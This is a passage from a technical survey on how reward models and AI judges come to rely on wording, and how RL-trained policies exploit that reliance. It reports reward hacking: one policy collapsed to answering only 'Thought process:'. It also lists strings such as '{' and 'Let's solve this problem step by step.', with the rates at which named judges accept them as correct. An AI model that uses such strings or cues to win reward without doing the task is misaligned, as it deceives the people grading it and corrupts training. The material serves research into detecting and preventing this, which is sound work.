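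Tests of particular phrases give mixed results. Zhang and colleagues' results for affirmative openers, which aren't quite compliments, fit the pattern in which AI judges favour an ingratiating style more than reward models do. But in Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's search, the reward model favoured praise for the user's vigilance and the AI judge usually didn't. That search kept only features the judge disfavoured, so it provides little evidence of how often AI judges favour praise.

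A direct test would repeat the four-answer comparison for 18 − 12 with many other questions and more natural compliments. Comparing the columns would measure the effect of praise, and comparing the rows would measure the effect of agreeing with a false claim. The test could also show whether a compliment makes up for a mistake. Subjective questions, where excessive praise is most common, would require human ratings instead of an answer key.

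AI judges also differ from reward models because their instructions can change what they reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues asked their judges which response was better. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rubrics for 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The supportiveness rubric rewarded responses that "validate their views", and the social harmony rubric rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

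The researchers then trained copies of a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with GRPO against judges that used either these rubrics or rubrics for the opposite values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the original rubrics and 36.9% with the opposite ones, and it was higher with the original rubric for all 20 values. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to cause the problem, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A developer who asks an AI judge to reward supportiveness should therefore check whether the rubric also penalises disagreement.

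## Where does the reliance on wording come from?

Part of the reliance comes from annotation artifacts, which are patterns in labeled training data that predict the label but are irrelevant to the task. Researchers had documented them in other language datasets years before chat assistants became common.

### Annotation artifacts

The best-known case is natural language inference, in which a model decides whether one sentence makes another true, makes it false or leaves it open. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers read a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind. For the caption "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave the examples "There are animals outdoors" (true), "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" (open) and "The pets are sitting on a couch" (false).

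Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple classifier on the second sentence alone. The classifier was right 67.0% of the time on SNLI, even though the label describes how the two sentences relate and should not be predictable from one of them. Always guessing the most common label would have been right 34.3% of the time. On MultiNLI, a similar dataset with more varied text, the classifier was right 52% to 54% of the time.

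Certain words predicted the label. Workers often wrote false sentences by negating something, so "no", "never" and "nobody" indicated contradiction. "Cat" did too, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs. True sentences often contained general words such as "animal" and "outdoors", which workers may have copied from the instructions. More capable models also seem to have used these clues. One of the best models of the time scored 93.4% on the examples that the simple classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest, although the rest may also have been harder.

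In preference data, the prompt corresponds to the first sentence in SNLI. If the wording of two responses predicts which one the annotator chose, a reward model can lower its training loss without checking either response against the prompt. But SNLI's workers wrote the sentences themselves, and preference annotators usually choose between responses that language models wrote. A pattern in preference data can therefore come from the annotators' taste or from some difference in how the two responses were produced.

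*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes an extreme case of the second kind in the released code for LoRe, an earlier method for personalised reward modelling. The code stored each preferred response as plain text and each rejected response as a list, so the format alone revealed the label. After corrections to this and another error, accuracy on unseen pairs fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the reward model LoRe started from.

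Deleting the easy examples doesn't reliably solve the problem. Gururangan and colleagues point out that after removing every contradiction containing "no", most of the remaining sentences with "no" have one of the other two labels, so the word still helps predict the label. Attempts to remove a preference for long answers may have had a similar result. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, whose developers had curated the preference data to remove this preference, penalised wordiness instead. These models sometimes scored a concise wrong answer to a school mathematics problem above a wordy correct one.

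### How an imbalance becomes a score

Most imbalances are much smaller than the one in LoRe's code, but Bradley–Terry training turns even a small one into points. Take pairs of equally good responses in which only one response contains a certain cue, and suppose annotators choose that response in a share $p$ of the pairs. Let $w$ be the number of points the reward model adds for the cue. The score gap is then $w$, and the model predicts that the response with the cue wins with probability $\sigma(w) = 1/(1+e^{-w})$. The average training penalty is

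$$L(w) = -p \ln \sigma(w) - (1-p)\ln\big(1-\sigma(w)\big)$$

The slope of this function is $\sigma(w) - p$. Training therefore raises $w$ as long as the predicted share is below the actual one, lowers it when the predicted share is above, and stops when the two are equal:

$$\sigma(w) = p \quad\Longrightarrow\quad w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

This is the usual result for logistic regression, and *From Approximation to Emergence* describes reward model training as a logistic regression on differences in reward.

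Bharadwaj and colleagues counted such imbalances in a sample of 2,500 pairs from the training data of several popular reward models. When only one response contained jargon, it was the preferred one 54.4% of the time. When only one was formatted as a list, it was the preferred one 65.5% of the time. If those pairs were otherwise even, training would produce these weights:

$$w_{\text{jargon}} = \ln\frac{0.544}{0.456} \approx 0.18 \qquad\qquad w_{\text{list}} = \ln\frac{0.655}{0.345} \approx 0.64$$

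The formula doesn't depend on how often the cue appears. Pairs in which both responses contain the cue, or neither does, have no effect on $w$, so a rare phrase gets the same weight as a common one if the imbalance is the same. The weight of a rare phrase takes longer to learn, because fewer pairs affect it, and it is more likely to be distorted by chance. Suppose 20 pairs differ in a phrase that annotators don't care about. There is about a 6% chance that the response with the phrase wins at least 14 of them, and a 14–6 split gives a weight of 0.85, more than the weight for lists. Large datasets contain thousands of rare phrases, so some will get high weights by chance.

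The assumption that the pairs are otherwise even is a strong one. Suppose annotators don't care about jargon at all and choose the better answer 80% of the time, and the technical answer happens to be the better one in 60% of pairs. It then wins

$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 56\%$$

of the comparisons. A reward model that couldn't recognise quality would give jargon a weight of 0.24. One that recognised quality perfectly would give 1.39 points for being the better answer and nothing for jargon. The same labels can therefore produce a strong reliance on wording in a weak reward model and none in a capable one.

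This is why researchers disagree about what a correlation between a word and a label means. *Competency Problems* (2021) argues that in tasks requiring real language understanding, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, because a word's meaning depends on its context. It adds that even mild correlations lead models to give simple features too much weight. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can correlate with the label even if changing the word would never change the label, as in the jargon example. A word can also affect the label without correlating with it. If annotators liked jargon but technical answers were more often wrong, the two effects could cancel and leave jargon with a 50% win rate. Eisenstein concludes that someone who knows the subject has to decide which correlations are a problem. That seems right for preference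 data, since it would make no sense to require that answers containing insults win 50% of the time.

A simple imbalance in the preference datasets also can't explain the largest effects. Zhou and colleagues found that about 53% of hedged texts were rejected, which would justify a penalty of roughly 0.12 points, but the reward model trained on those datasets scored hedged openings almost six points below plain ones.

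### Do reward models exaggerate what is in the labels?

Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models may amplify subtle patterns in their training data. They tested four reward models, all trained on a public dataset from Skywork, and three proprietary AI judges. They used RATE's double rewriting to make test pairs for the five features described earlier (length, lists, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness).

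They report two measures for each feature. Skew is the share of pairs in which the scorer chose the version with more of the feature. Miscalibration is the share in which the scorer's choice differed from the majority vote of three human raters. The reward models' miscalibration averaged 39.4% over the five features. The AI judges differed most from the raters on length and vagueness.

Skew and miscalibration can diverge. For lists, the reward models' skew was 89.5%, almost the same as the raters', and their miscalibration was only about 13%. For jargon, the reward models chose the technical version 47.5% of the time and the raters 20.9%. The two sets of choices differed on slightly over 50% of pairs, when unrelated choices would differ on about 49%. The reward models' choices therefore seem unrelated to which answers people thought the jargon suited.

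The claim about amplification rests on correlations between the difference in each feature across two responses and the choice between them. The average correlation was −0.12 for the human raters and +0.36 for a strong reward model. The paper calls the features nearly three times as predictive of the model's preferences as of people's, but this compares only the sizes of the correlations. Their signs are opposite, meaning that on average the raters slightly disfavored these features while the reward model favored them.

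Amplifying a pattern usually means learning a stronger preference for it than the training labels contained. These correlations can't show whether reward models do this, because the human figure comes from new raters who judged rewritten pairs, not from the people and programs that labelled the training data. The training labels favoured jargon 54.4% of the time, the reward models 47.5%, and the new raters 20.9%. On this evidence, the reward models learned from labels that the new raters would have disagreed with, and didn't exaggerate the labels' preference for jargon.

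The correlations also do not distinguish narrow wins from clear ones. If a reward model learned exactly the 0.18 points for jargon that its labels justify, it would choose the more technical of two otherwise identical answers every time, even though its scores correctly predict that people would do so 54.4% of the time. Its choices would correlate with jargon far more strongly than people's choices do, without any exaggeration in the scores. A better test would compare the model's average predicted probability with the share of labels that favour the feature, using unseen pairs from the training dataset.

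The case for amplification is stronger for length. The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while the raters chose it 33.7% of the time. A change of raters is less likely to explain this gap, because the correlation between length and preference was about the same in the training sample as among the new raters. The raters agreed on individual pairs no more often than expected by chance, but their overall preference for the shorter version is too large to be due to chance. Vagueness shows a similar pattern, although in that case the raters were three of the researchers, who knew what they were testing.

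### Most of these labels came from another model

Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the preferred responses in the training data as chosen by humans. Most of them were not. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, list who labelled each part of the original release:

| Labelled by | Pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM, a reward model | 59,539 | 73% |
| People | 13,930 | 17% |
| GPT-4 | 8,504 | 10% |

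Bharadwaj and colleagues used a later version with about 77,000 pairs, so the shares may differ slightly. The 54.4% figure for jargon probably still reflects ArmoRM's choices more than anyone's opinion of technical language, which could explain why the new raters disagreed with it.

Each of ArmoRM's pairs came from five responses that a Llama model wrote to the same prompt. The response that ArmoRM scored highest became the preferred one, and the one it scored lowest became the rejected one. A reward model trained on these pairs could therefore learn any reliance on wording that ArmoRM has. In the experiments described earlier, ArmoRM usually gave lower scores to responses with exclamation marks and higher scores to those with a high confidence rating.

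Labels from a reward model can also strengthen a preference. People are inconsistent, so a slight liking for jargon produces a win rate slightly above 50%. But a reward model that adds 0.18 points for jargon always picks the more technical of two otherwise equal responses. With $p = 1$, the formula for $w$ has no finite answer, and a second reward model trained on such labels would keep raising its weight for jargon as long as training continued. Real responses differ in many other ways, which keeps the win rate well below 100%. The effect would still be amplification in the usual sense, but neither study measured it.

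Liu and colleagues noticed that ArmoRM often rated responses from a Llama model with 8 billion parameters above those from versions with 70 billion. They attributed this to a bias in the ratings and subtracted 0.1 from all the smaller model's scores before selecting pairs. The correction changed which pairs entered the dataset, but not which response in a pair counted as better.

Bharadwaj and colleagues weakened reward models' reliance on several features by retraining the same models on 500 to 1,000 extra pairs per feature. This shows that relabelling can change a reliance once it exists, but it doesn't prove that the original labels caused it.

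### What reward models memorise

A reward model can fit its labels by learning general rules or by memorising individual pairs. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, separated the two. They trained 25 copies of a small reward model, each on a different part of the same dataset, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 copies and missing from that of the other 5. For each pair they calculated

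$$\text{memorisation} = \overline{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{trained on the pair}) - \overline{P}(\text{correct} \mid \text{not trained on it})$$

where $\overline{P}$ is the average probability that the copies assigned to the annotator's actual choice. A value near 0 means that the copies predict the pair equally well without having seen it. A value near 1 means that they get it right only after training on it.

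They did this for PRISM, in which people from many countries rated responses from 21 chat models, and for Community Alignment, in which one model wrote all the responses. Automatic tools labelled each response for 84 features, and a small neural network estimated how much each group of features contributed to the results. The table shows the average size of some feature groups' contributions to performance on unseen pairs. Figures are comparable within a column.

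| Feature group | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.44 | – |
| Length and complexity | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.25 | 0.07 |
| Emotion | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| Who the user was | 0.09 | 0.50 |
| Politeness | 0.05 | 0.07 |
| Sycophancy | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Politeness and sycophancy mattered little in either dataset. But the reward models never received the name of the model that wrote a response, so they had to infer it from style, including usual openers and stock phrases. The first row for PRISM therefore probably includes some of the effect of wording.

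The reward models' ranking of the 21 chat models closely followed the users' ranking. If people like a chat model because its answers are more accurate, answers containing the phrases it often uses will also win more than half of their comparisons, and a reward model may learn to score answers partly on those phrases. When an answer from an unpopular model won, the copies often misranked the pair unless they had trained on it.

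The copies also predicted that the longer or more complex response would win, and they had to memorise the exceptions, which included preferred answers of a single word. Similarly, they predicted that compliance would beat refusal and had to memorise the refusals that won. Memorised exceptions don't help with new responses, so only the crude rule carries over. The copies don't seem to have learned a rule that favours flattering the user's view, since they did noticeably worse on unseen pairs where only the preferred response accepted the user's framing without question.

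Community Alignment also contained an artifact like the one in SNLI. The large figure for users comes mostly from people with at most a secondary education. The copies predicted this group's choices poorly unless they had been trained on them. Almost all of these people joined in a second wave of recruitment. The researchers found no difference in their English or topics, and concluded that the reward models were memorising how the data had been collected.

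Verhoeven and colleagues also argue that reward models memorise the wrong pairs, because memorisation was highest on pairs where the user's preference was strongest. The training objective for PRISM encouraged a wider score gap on those pairs, which partly explains the pattern there. The pattern also appeared in Community Alignment, whose objective had no such term, and this makes the argument more convincing.

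The experiment probably overstates how much ordinary reward models memorise, because the copies trained for three passes over the data even though their accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one. The main copies had only 1 billion parameters, but a smaller test with 3 billion gave similar results. The estimates are also associations that no one checked by editing the responses.

### What the base model contributes

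Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, its base model, which already has tendencies of its own. *RewardBench 2* (2025) found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model or its family, even when the results are separated by training data. The training data also mattered. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, a family of open models, favoured Tulu's responses more than reward models trained on Skywork's data did.

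*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) followed up a difference between two reward models in the earlier vocabulary test. When scoring answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, GRM-Gemma2-2B had scored "LOVE" highest and GRM-Llama3.2-3B "freedom", even though the same developer had trained both on the same preference data. The new study used 54 versions of the question and two published word lists, one of agency words, which concern individual goals ("success", "ability"), and one of communion words, which concern relationships ("family", "friendship").

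When the question asked for something good, reward models built on Llama ranked agency words higher than those built on Gemma, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed when the question asked for something bad. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for the Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for the Llama-based models.

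The researchers found the same split in the language models underlying the reward models. When they ranked words by how likely each model was to answer with them, agency words ranked higher in Llama and communion words ranked higher in Gemma, in both the pretrained and chat versions. The split also held for "freedom" and "love" in all 21 pairings of a Gemma 2 chat model with a Llama 3 chat model of up to 70 billion parameters, and the gap tended to grow with model size.

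To rule out other causes, they trained their own reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical data and settings. The gap was widest at the start. With Skywork's 77,000 pairs, it narrowed for roughly the first third of training, then levelled off without closing. When they trained on samples of different sizes from a second dataset, it took about 100,000 pairs or more to largely remove the gap, which is more than Skywork's whole dataset.

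Even 100,000 pairs may not be enough to close the gap for other models. Reward models built on Qwen favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based ones, and their gap to the other two families remained after 100,000 pairs. The two GRM models also kept a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but they are weaker evidence about ordinary training because theirs includes a term that preserves the base model's ability to write text and may also preserve its tendencies.

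Christian and colleagues leave open how the tendencies survive, but part of the answer may lie in how training on one pair affects the scores of other responses. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, derive this effect for a reward model in which only the output layer changes:

$$\Delta r(\text{new response}) \;\propto\; \big\langle h_{\text{new}},\; h_{\text{chosen}} - h_{\text{rejected}} \big\rangle$$

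Each $h$ is the list of numbers the base model uses to represent a response, and the angle brackets measure how well two lists align. A new response gains points if the base model represents it as more like the chosen response than the rejected one. The same label can therefore affect scores differently with two base models, because they differ in which responses they represent as similar.

The main limitation for studying wording is that "love" and "freedom" are different answers, not lexical cues. Fein and colleagues' results offer rough evidence on hedges, because their Skywork models share a training pipeline but have different base models. The Llama and Qwen versions with 8 billion parameters lost similar amounts of accuracy when the correct answer contained a hedge, so the penalty for hedges seems to come mostly from the shared training, or from something both base models have in common.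 Agreement with users also seems to depend on the training, since AllenAI-Llama-8B adopted the user's wrong answer almost twice as often as Skywork-Llama-8B, although both are built on Llama 3.1 8B. Three models are too few to settle either point.

The origin of AI judges' preferences is harder to trace. The three judges in Bharadwaj and colleagues' study are proprietary, so outsiders can't search their training data for imbalances or retrain them from a different base model.

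### When word probabilities are the score

The way a model computes its score also matters. Unlike a conventional reward model, an implicit reward model has no separate output layer for the score. It compares how likely a trained language model is to write the response with how likely the starting model was:

$$r(x, y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi_{\text{trained}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

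Here $\beta$ is a constant. This kind of score comes from direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a chat model on preference pairs without building a reward model first.

Razin and colleagues trained conventional and implicit reward models from the same language models, with the same data and the same Bradley–Terry loss. In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four responses that agreed, which were always preferred, and four that disagreed. Both kinds of reward model learned to rank these eight responses perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the responses, the conventional models still ranked every pair correctly, but the implicit ones were right only about 2% of the time.

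Guessing would give 50%, so the implicit reward models mostly scored the paraphrases the wrong way round. Their training raises the probability of the exact words in the preferred response. Because probabilities must add up to one, other words become less likely, which can include those of a paraphrase. A response can therefore receive a lower score for expressing the preferred view in different words.

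Eight fixed responses make an unusually narrow training set, but the researchers also repeated the comparison with six language models and UltraFeedback, a large set of ordinary chat responses. The implicit reward models were again less accurate than the conventional ones when GPT-4.1 paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and programming questions, where the subject changed as well as the wording, the implicit models did about as well as the conventional ones or better. The conventional models also lost some accuracy on the paraphrased and translated responses, so they too depend on the original wording to some extent.

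## When does training exploit a wording cue?

A small reward bonus for a phrase can make a policy use it in most of its answers. Whether this happens depends heavily on how often the policy already produces the phrase, because reinforcement learning can only reward text the policy produces.

### Why a small bonus can be enough

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual training objective. It is the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

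$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy and $r$ is the reward. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence term is the average of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ over the policy's responses. It is zero if the policy hasn't changed, and the constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty for changing.

At the optimum, moving a little probability from one response to another can't raise the objective. This requires $r - \beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{start}})$ to be the same for every response, so

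$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Now suppose that a phrase adds $b$ points to any response. Let $p$ be the share of responses that contain it at the start and $p^*$ the share at the optimum. The rest of the reward cancels, which leaves

$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\; e^{\,b/\beta}$$

If a phrase appears in 1% of responses and adds 0.5 points to the reward, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the odds of using it rise by a factor of $e^5 \approx 148$, from about 0.01 to 1.5. The phrase then appears in about 60% of responses. The table repeats the calculation for other values.

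| Bonus | Starts at 1%, β = 0.1 | Starts at 0.01%, β = 0.1 | Starts at 1%, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7% | 0.03% | 1.2% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 0.5 | 60% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.9 | 99% | 45% | 5.8% |

The last row is roughly the bonus that Skywork-V2-8B gave to coding answers for ending with "Hope this helps!"

The penalty does little in the 60% case because it is small for a stock phrase. Raising the phrase's frequency from 1% to 60% of responses increases the average reward by about 0.30 points and the penalty by about 0.21. Even using the phrase in every response would incur a penalty of only $0.1 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.46$ points.

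The calculation assumes that the phrase receives the same bonus everywhere and that responses with it are otherwise no better or worse than those without it. It also assumes that training reaches the optimum, which real training rarely does. This last assumption matters most for rare phrases. The formula predicts the full increase for any phrase with a nonzero starting probability, but a policy that never writes the phrase during training can't learn that it raises the reward.

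### A policy that wrote only "Thought process:"

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run that collapsed in this way. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on 30,000 questions, with the much larger Qwen2.5-72B as the judge. The judge received the question, a reference answer and the policy's response, and assessed whether the response matched the reference. During training, the responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens.

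The researchers then gave the trained policy 5,000 new questions. In 94% of cases, its whole response was "Thought Process:", and in another 3% it was "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge accepted about 90% of these empty responses as correct. The run included a KL penalty, but with $\beta = 0.01$ it was too weak to prevent this behavior.

An opener that replaces the answer is closer to an extreme case, in which wording gets the full reward without any substance. It isn't a lexical cue in the strict sense, because the substance changes too.

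Zhao and colleagues tested how common the flaw was by submitting ten worthless responses to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The ten were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six openers, including "Solution" in four languages. The table gives false-positive rates, or how often each judge accepted a worthless response as correct.

| Judge | Average over all tests | Worst single test | "Thought process:" on MATH |
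|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 88.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 76.9% | 92.0% | 89.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 87.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 22.3% |
| Omni-Judge | 14.3% | 54.1% | 38.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 24.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.4% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| General-Verifier | 9.7% | 87.0% | 55.2% |
| OpenAI o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | 10.8% |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.3% |

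For training, a reward model's worst case is more informative than its average, because a policy can exploit the model with a single string. General-Verifier, a model built to check answers, had one of the lower average acceptance rates for such strings, but it accepted "Thought process:" on 87% of a set of competition problems.

Blocking known strings wouldn't help much. When the researchers searched 1.5 million short texts for phrases similar in meaning to the ones they had tested, many of those worked too. GPT-4o accepted "Let's do this step by step." as an answer to half the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions.

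Oddly, Qwen2.5-72B did much worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. Zhao and colleagues suspect that large judges solve the problem themselves and then compare the reference answer with their own solution rather than with the response they were supposed to grade. In support of this, removing the question from the judge's prompt cut the larger model's average false-positive rate on GSM8K from 88% to zero. On open-ended reasoning questions, however, the rate fell only from 62% to 50%, so this can't be the whole explanation.

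Newer judges are better at rejecting worthless responses, though not uniformly. Lyu and colleagues tried 14 such responses on two Qwen models from 2026. Qwen3.8-27B accepted "Thought process:" on 1.5% of problems and "True" on 0.4%, and rejected the other 12 every time. Qwen3.6-35B accepted "Thought process:" on 3.2% of problems but a lone "{" on 84.7%.

### A known bonus for certain words

In a run like the one that collapsed, nobody knows the judge's flaw in advance, so it is hard to study how a policy learns to exploit it. Wang, Hao and colleagues avoided this problem by planting a flaw themselves, the 0.5-point bonus described earlier. One judge scored quality against a rubric, and a second checked for the rewarded feature. The policy received only the total score, but the researchers could track the two parts separately.

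The rewarded words were related to "empower" in the instruction-following tasks, while in the health questions they were closing phrases with "feel free", such as invitations to ask more questions.

The researchers considered exploitation to have started when the average total exceeded the average quality score by a set margin and the feature also appeared in a set share of the highest-scoring responses. They tried 12 combinations of these two thresholds, such as a margin of 0.10 with a share of 20%, and took the most common starting step.

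| Task | Rewarded feature | Exploitation begins | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health questions | Blessings and warm closings | Step 68 | 1.02 |
| Health questions | "Feel free" phrases | Step 91 | 0.91 |
| Health questions | Self-praise | Step 460 | 0.57 |
| Instruction following | "Empower" words | Step 116 | 1.09 |
| Instruction following | Three-part format | Step 301 | 0.86 |
| Instruction following | Self-praise | Step 478 | 0.53 |

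The odds ratio is the researchers' explanation for the timing. It measures whether a feature tended to accompany good answers during the first 60 steps, before any exploitation:

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{good})\,/\,\big(1-P(\text{feature} \mid \text{good})\big)}{P(\text{feature} \mid \text{poor})\,/\,\big(1-P(\text{feature} \mid \text{poor})\big)}$$

An answer counts as good if its quality score is above 0.5. If a word appeared in 20% of good answers and 10% of poor ones, the odds ratio would be $0.25/0.111 = 2.25$. A ratio of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and a ratio below 1 means it is more common in poor answers.

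Training makes good answers more likely, so a feature found mostly in good answers should also become more common, giving the policy more chances to earn the bonus. Self-praise had the lowest ratio in both tasks, and training took hundreds of steps longer to exploit it than the rewarded words.

Within each task, the higher the ratio, the earlier exploitation began. But there are only three runs per task, and four of the six ratios are close to 1. The features' starting frequencies might explain the order just as well, since chatbots often tell users to feel free to ask more and seldom praise their own answers.

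Once exploitation began, the exploited feature's frequency rose by at least 40% over the next 100 steps in every run except the one with the three-part format. The researchers think the format spread slowly because it is hard to produce. When they asked the untrained policy for each feature directly, it produced the format 66% of the time and the rewarded words every time, so words are about the easiest feature for a policy to exploit once it has found them.

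The size of the bonus mattered less than the formula for the optimum suggests. In the health questions, raising the bonus for "feel free" phrases from 0.3 to 1.0 moved the start of exploitation from step 133 to step 70. For the three-part format, the same increase moved the start only from step 316 to step 262.

Whether training exploits a wording cue may depend partly on the training algorithm. GRPO takes each response's reward, subtracts the average for its group, and divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If eight responses are equally good and two of them contain the rewarded words, those two get the same boost whether the reward model adds 0.3 or 1.0 for the words. The size of the bonus matters only when the responses also differ in quality.

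### What the bonus cost

After training, Wang, Hao and colleagues tested the policies on benchmarks without the bonus. The first column of results is for policies trained on instruction following, and the second is for those trained on health questions.

| Policy | IFBench (following instructions) | HealthBench (health advice) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| Trained without a bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
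| Trained with a bonus for words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Trained with a bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |

The bonus for "empower" words left the policy worse at following instructions than it had been before training. On health questions, the policy with the "feel free" bonus still improved, but by only 1.6 points instead of 4.6. Only the first result would count as reward hacking under the narrow definition, which requires true performance to get worse. Differences of a few points could vary between training runs, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

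A general benchmark might not have revealed the damage. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers, the policy trained with the "empower" bonus scored 9.5, and the one trained without a bonus scored 8.5. The researchers suspect that the judge also favors some of the exploited patterns.

### Finding the start in a training log

In ordinary training, developers can't see the quality part of the score separately, so they have to detect exploitation some other way. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent to do this, using a language model with tools for reading and analysing a training log. The agent has access to each step's prompts, responses and total scores, along with the rubrics, but not to the quality scores or the bonus.

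The agent first samples responses from early, middle and late in training and looks for a pattern that has become more common. It then counts the pattern at more steps to narrow down when the increase began. In one trial on the health questions, it noticed the "feel free" closings without any hint, measured how common they were at several steps, and settled on step 91 as the start of the increase, the same step the researchers identified.

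The agent's average estimates were off by 4 to 16 steps on five of the six runs and 82 steps late on the three-part format, for a total error of 120 steps. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, had a total error of 198 steps with the same underlying model and 269 to 420 with three Claude models. The specialised agent cost about five cents per log.

A simpler monitor did much worse. It judged three responses at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, without comparing steps, and raised no alarm on any of the three health runs. An answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks normal on its own, and the problem is visible only when the same ending keeps appearing.

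All six logs in the test contained a planted flaw that the policy had exploited, so the test can't measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm on a healthy run. A developer would need to know this, because the policy's style changes in many harmless ways during training and the agent might report some of them. The agent's explanations are less reliable than its dates. For the "feel free" run, it cited the right phrase as evidence but labelled the problem "length inflation".

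### Exposure

It would be better to know which flaw a policy will exploit before training starts. Lyu and colleagues propose a simple way to predict this from two measurements. A pattern's propensity is how often the policy produces it before reinforcement learning, and its false-positive rate is how often the judge accepts it. Their product is the pattern's exposure:

$$\text{exposure} = \text{propensity} \times \text{false-positive rate}$$

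Exposure times the number of responses per training step (256 in these experiments) is how many times per step the policy will initially earn a reward for the pattern.

In one example run, the judge was Qwen2.5-7B, and the researchers had fine-tuned the policy to sometimes produce two worthless answers.

| Pattern | Propensity | False-positive rate | Exposure | Rewards per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
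| "{" | 2.46% | 69% | 1.7% | 4.3 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.66% | 86% | 0.6% | 1.5 |

The policy exploited "{" first, at step 40. It wrote "{" almost four times as often as "Thought process:", so it received about three times as many rewards for "{". Someone auditing only the judge would have identified "Thought process:" as the bigger danger.

The main experiment used 14 patterns, seven judges and 36 training runs. The policy, a small model called Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned to solve mathematics problems. Before training, the researchers replaced 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of its fine-tuning examples with each pattern and rotated the amounts so each pattern was common in some runs and rare in others. They counted a pattern as exploited when accepted wrong answers of that kind rose by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations.

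Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 runs. In all 12, the first pattern to be exploited had the highest exposure, which is the product of false-positive rate and propensity. It had the highest false-positive rate in only six of those runs and the highest propensity in only two. In five, it had neither.

Doubling a pattern's exposure roughly halved the number of steps before the policy exploited it, as one would expect if the policy needs a certain number of rewards to learn it. Each pattern the policy exploited had earned between 234 and 804 rewards beforehand. During the 300 steps of training, the policy did not exploit any pattern that started below about 1.9 rewards per step.

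These results help explain why a judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to its safety in training. One judge graded ordinary answers with 97.9% accuracy, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. With the same hard problems and starting policies, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one. The more accurate judge accepted "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

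Closing one loophole also delayed exploitation only briefly. In two reruns, the researchers added a rule that rejected the pattern the policy had exploited first. The policy exploited a different pattern instead, 10 and 20 steps later than before. Exposure correctly predicted the new pattern in one of the two reruns. In the other, the predicted pattern did not become more common because the judge accepted it hardly more often than the policy's ordinary answers.

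Exposure predicts only which pattern spreads first. In the run with "{" and "Thought process:", the second pattern began to spread at step 50 and had replaced the first by the end of training. Once most of the responses that GRPO compares with each other are "{", the pattern that the judge accepts more often has the advantage. The false-positive rate therefore matters more later in training, as long as the policy still produces the alternative.

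### Why hard prompts make it worse

Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which the starting model had solved once or twice in eight attempts, and not on easy ones, which it had solved five to seven times. Lyu and colleagues attribute this to how GRPO calculates the advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces a response.

Suppose the judge accepts a share $q$ of the eight responses to a problem, and an accepted response earns 1 point and a rejected one 0. The average reward is then $q$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}$. An accepted response therefore gets an advantage of

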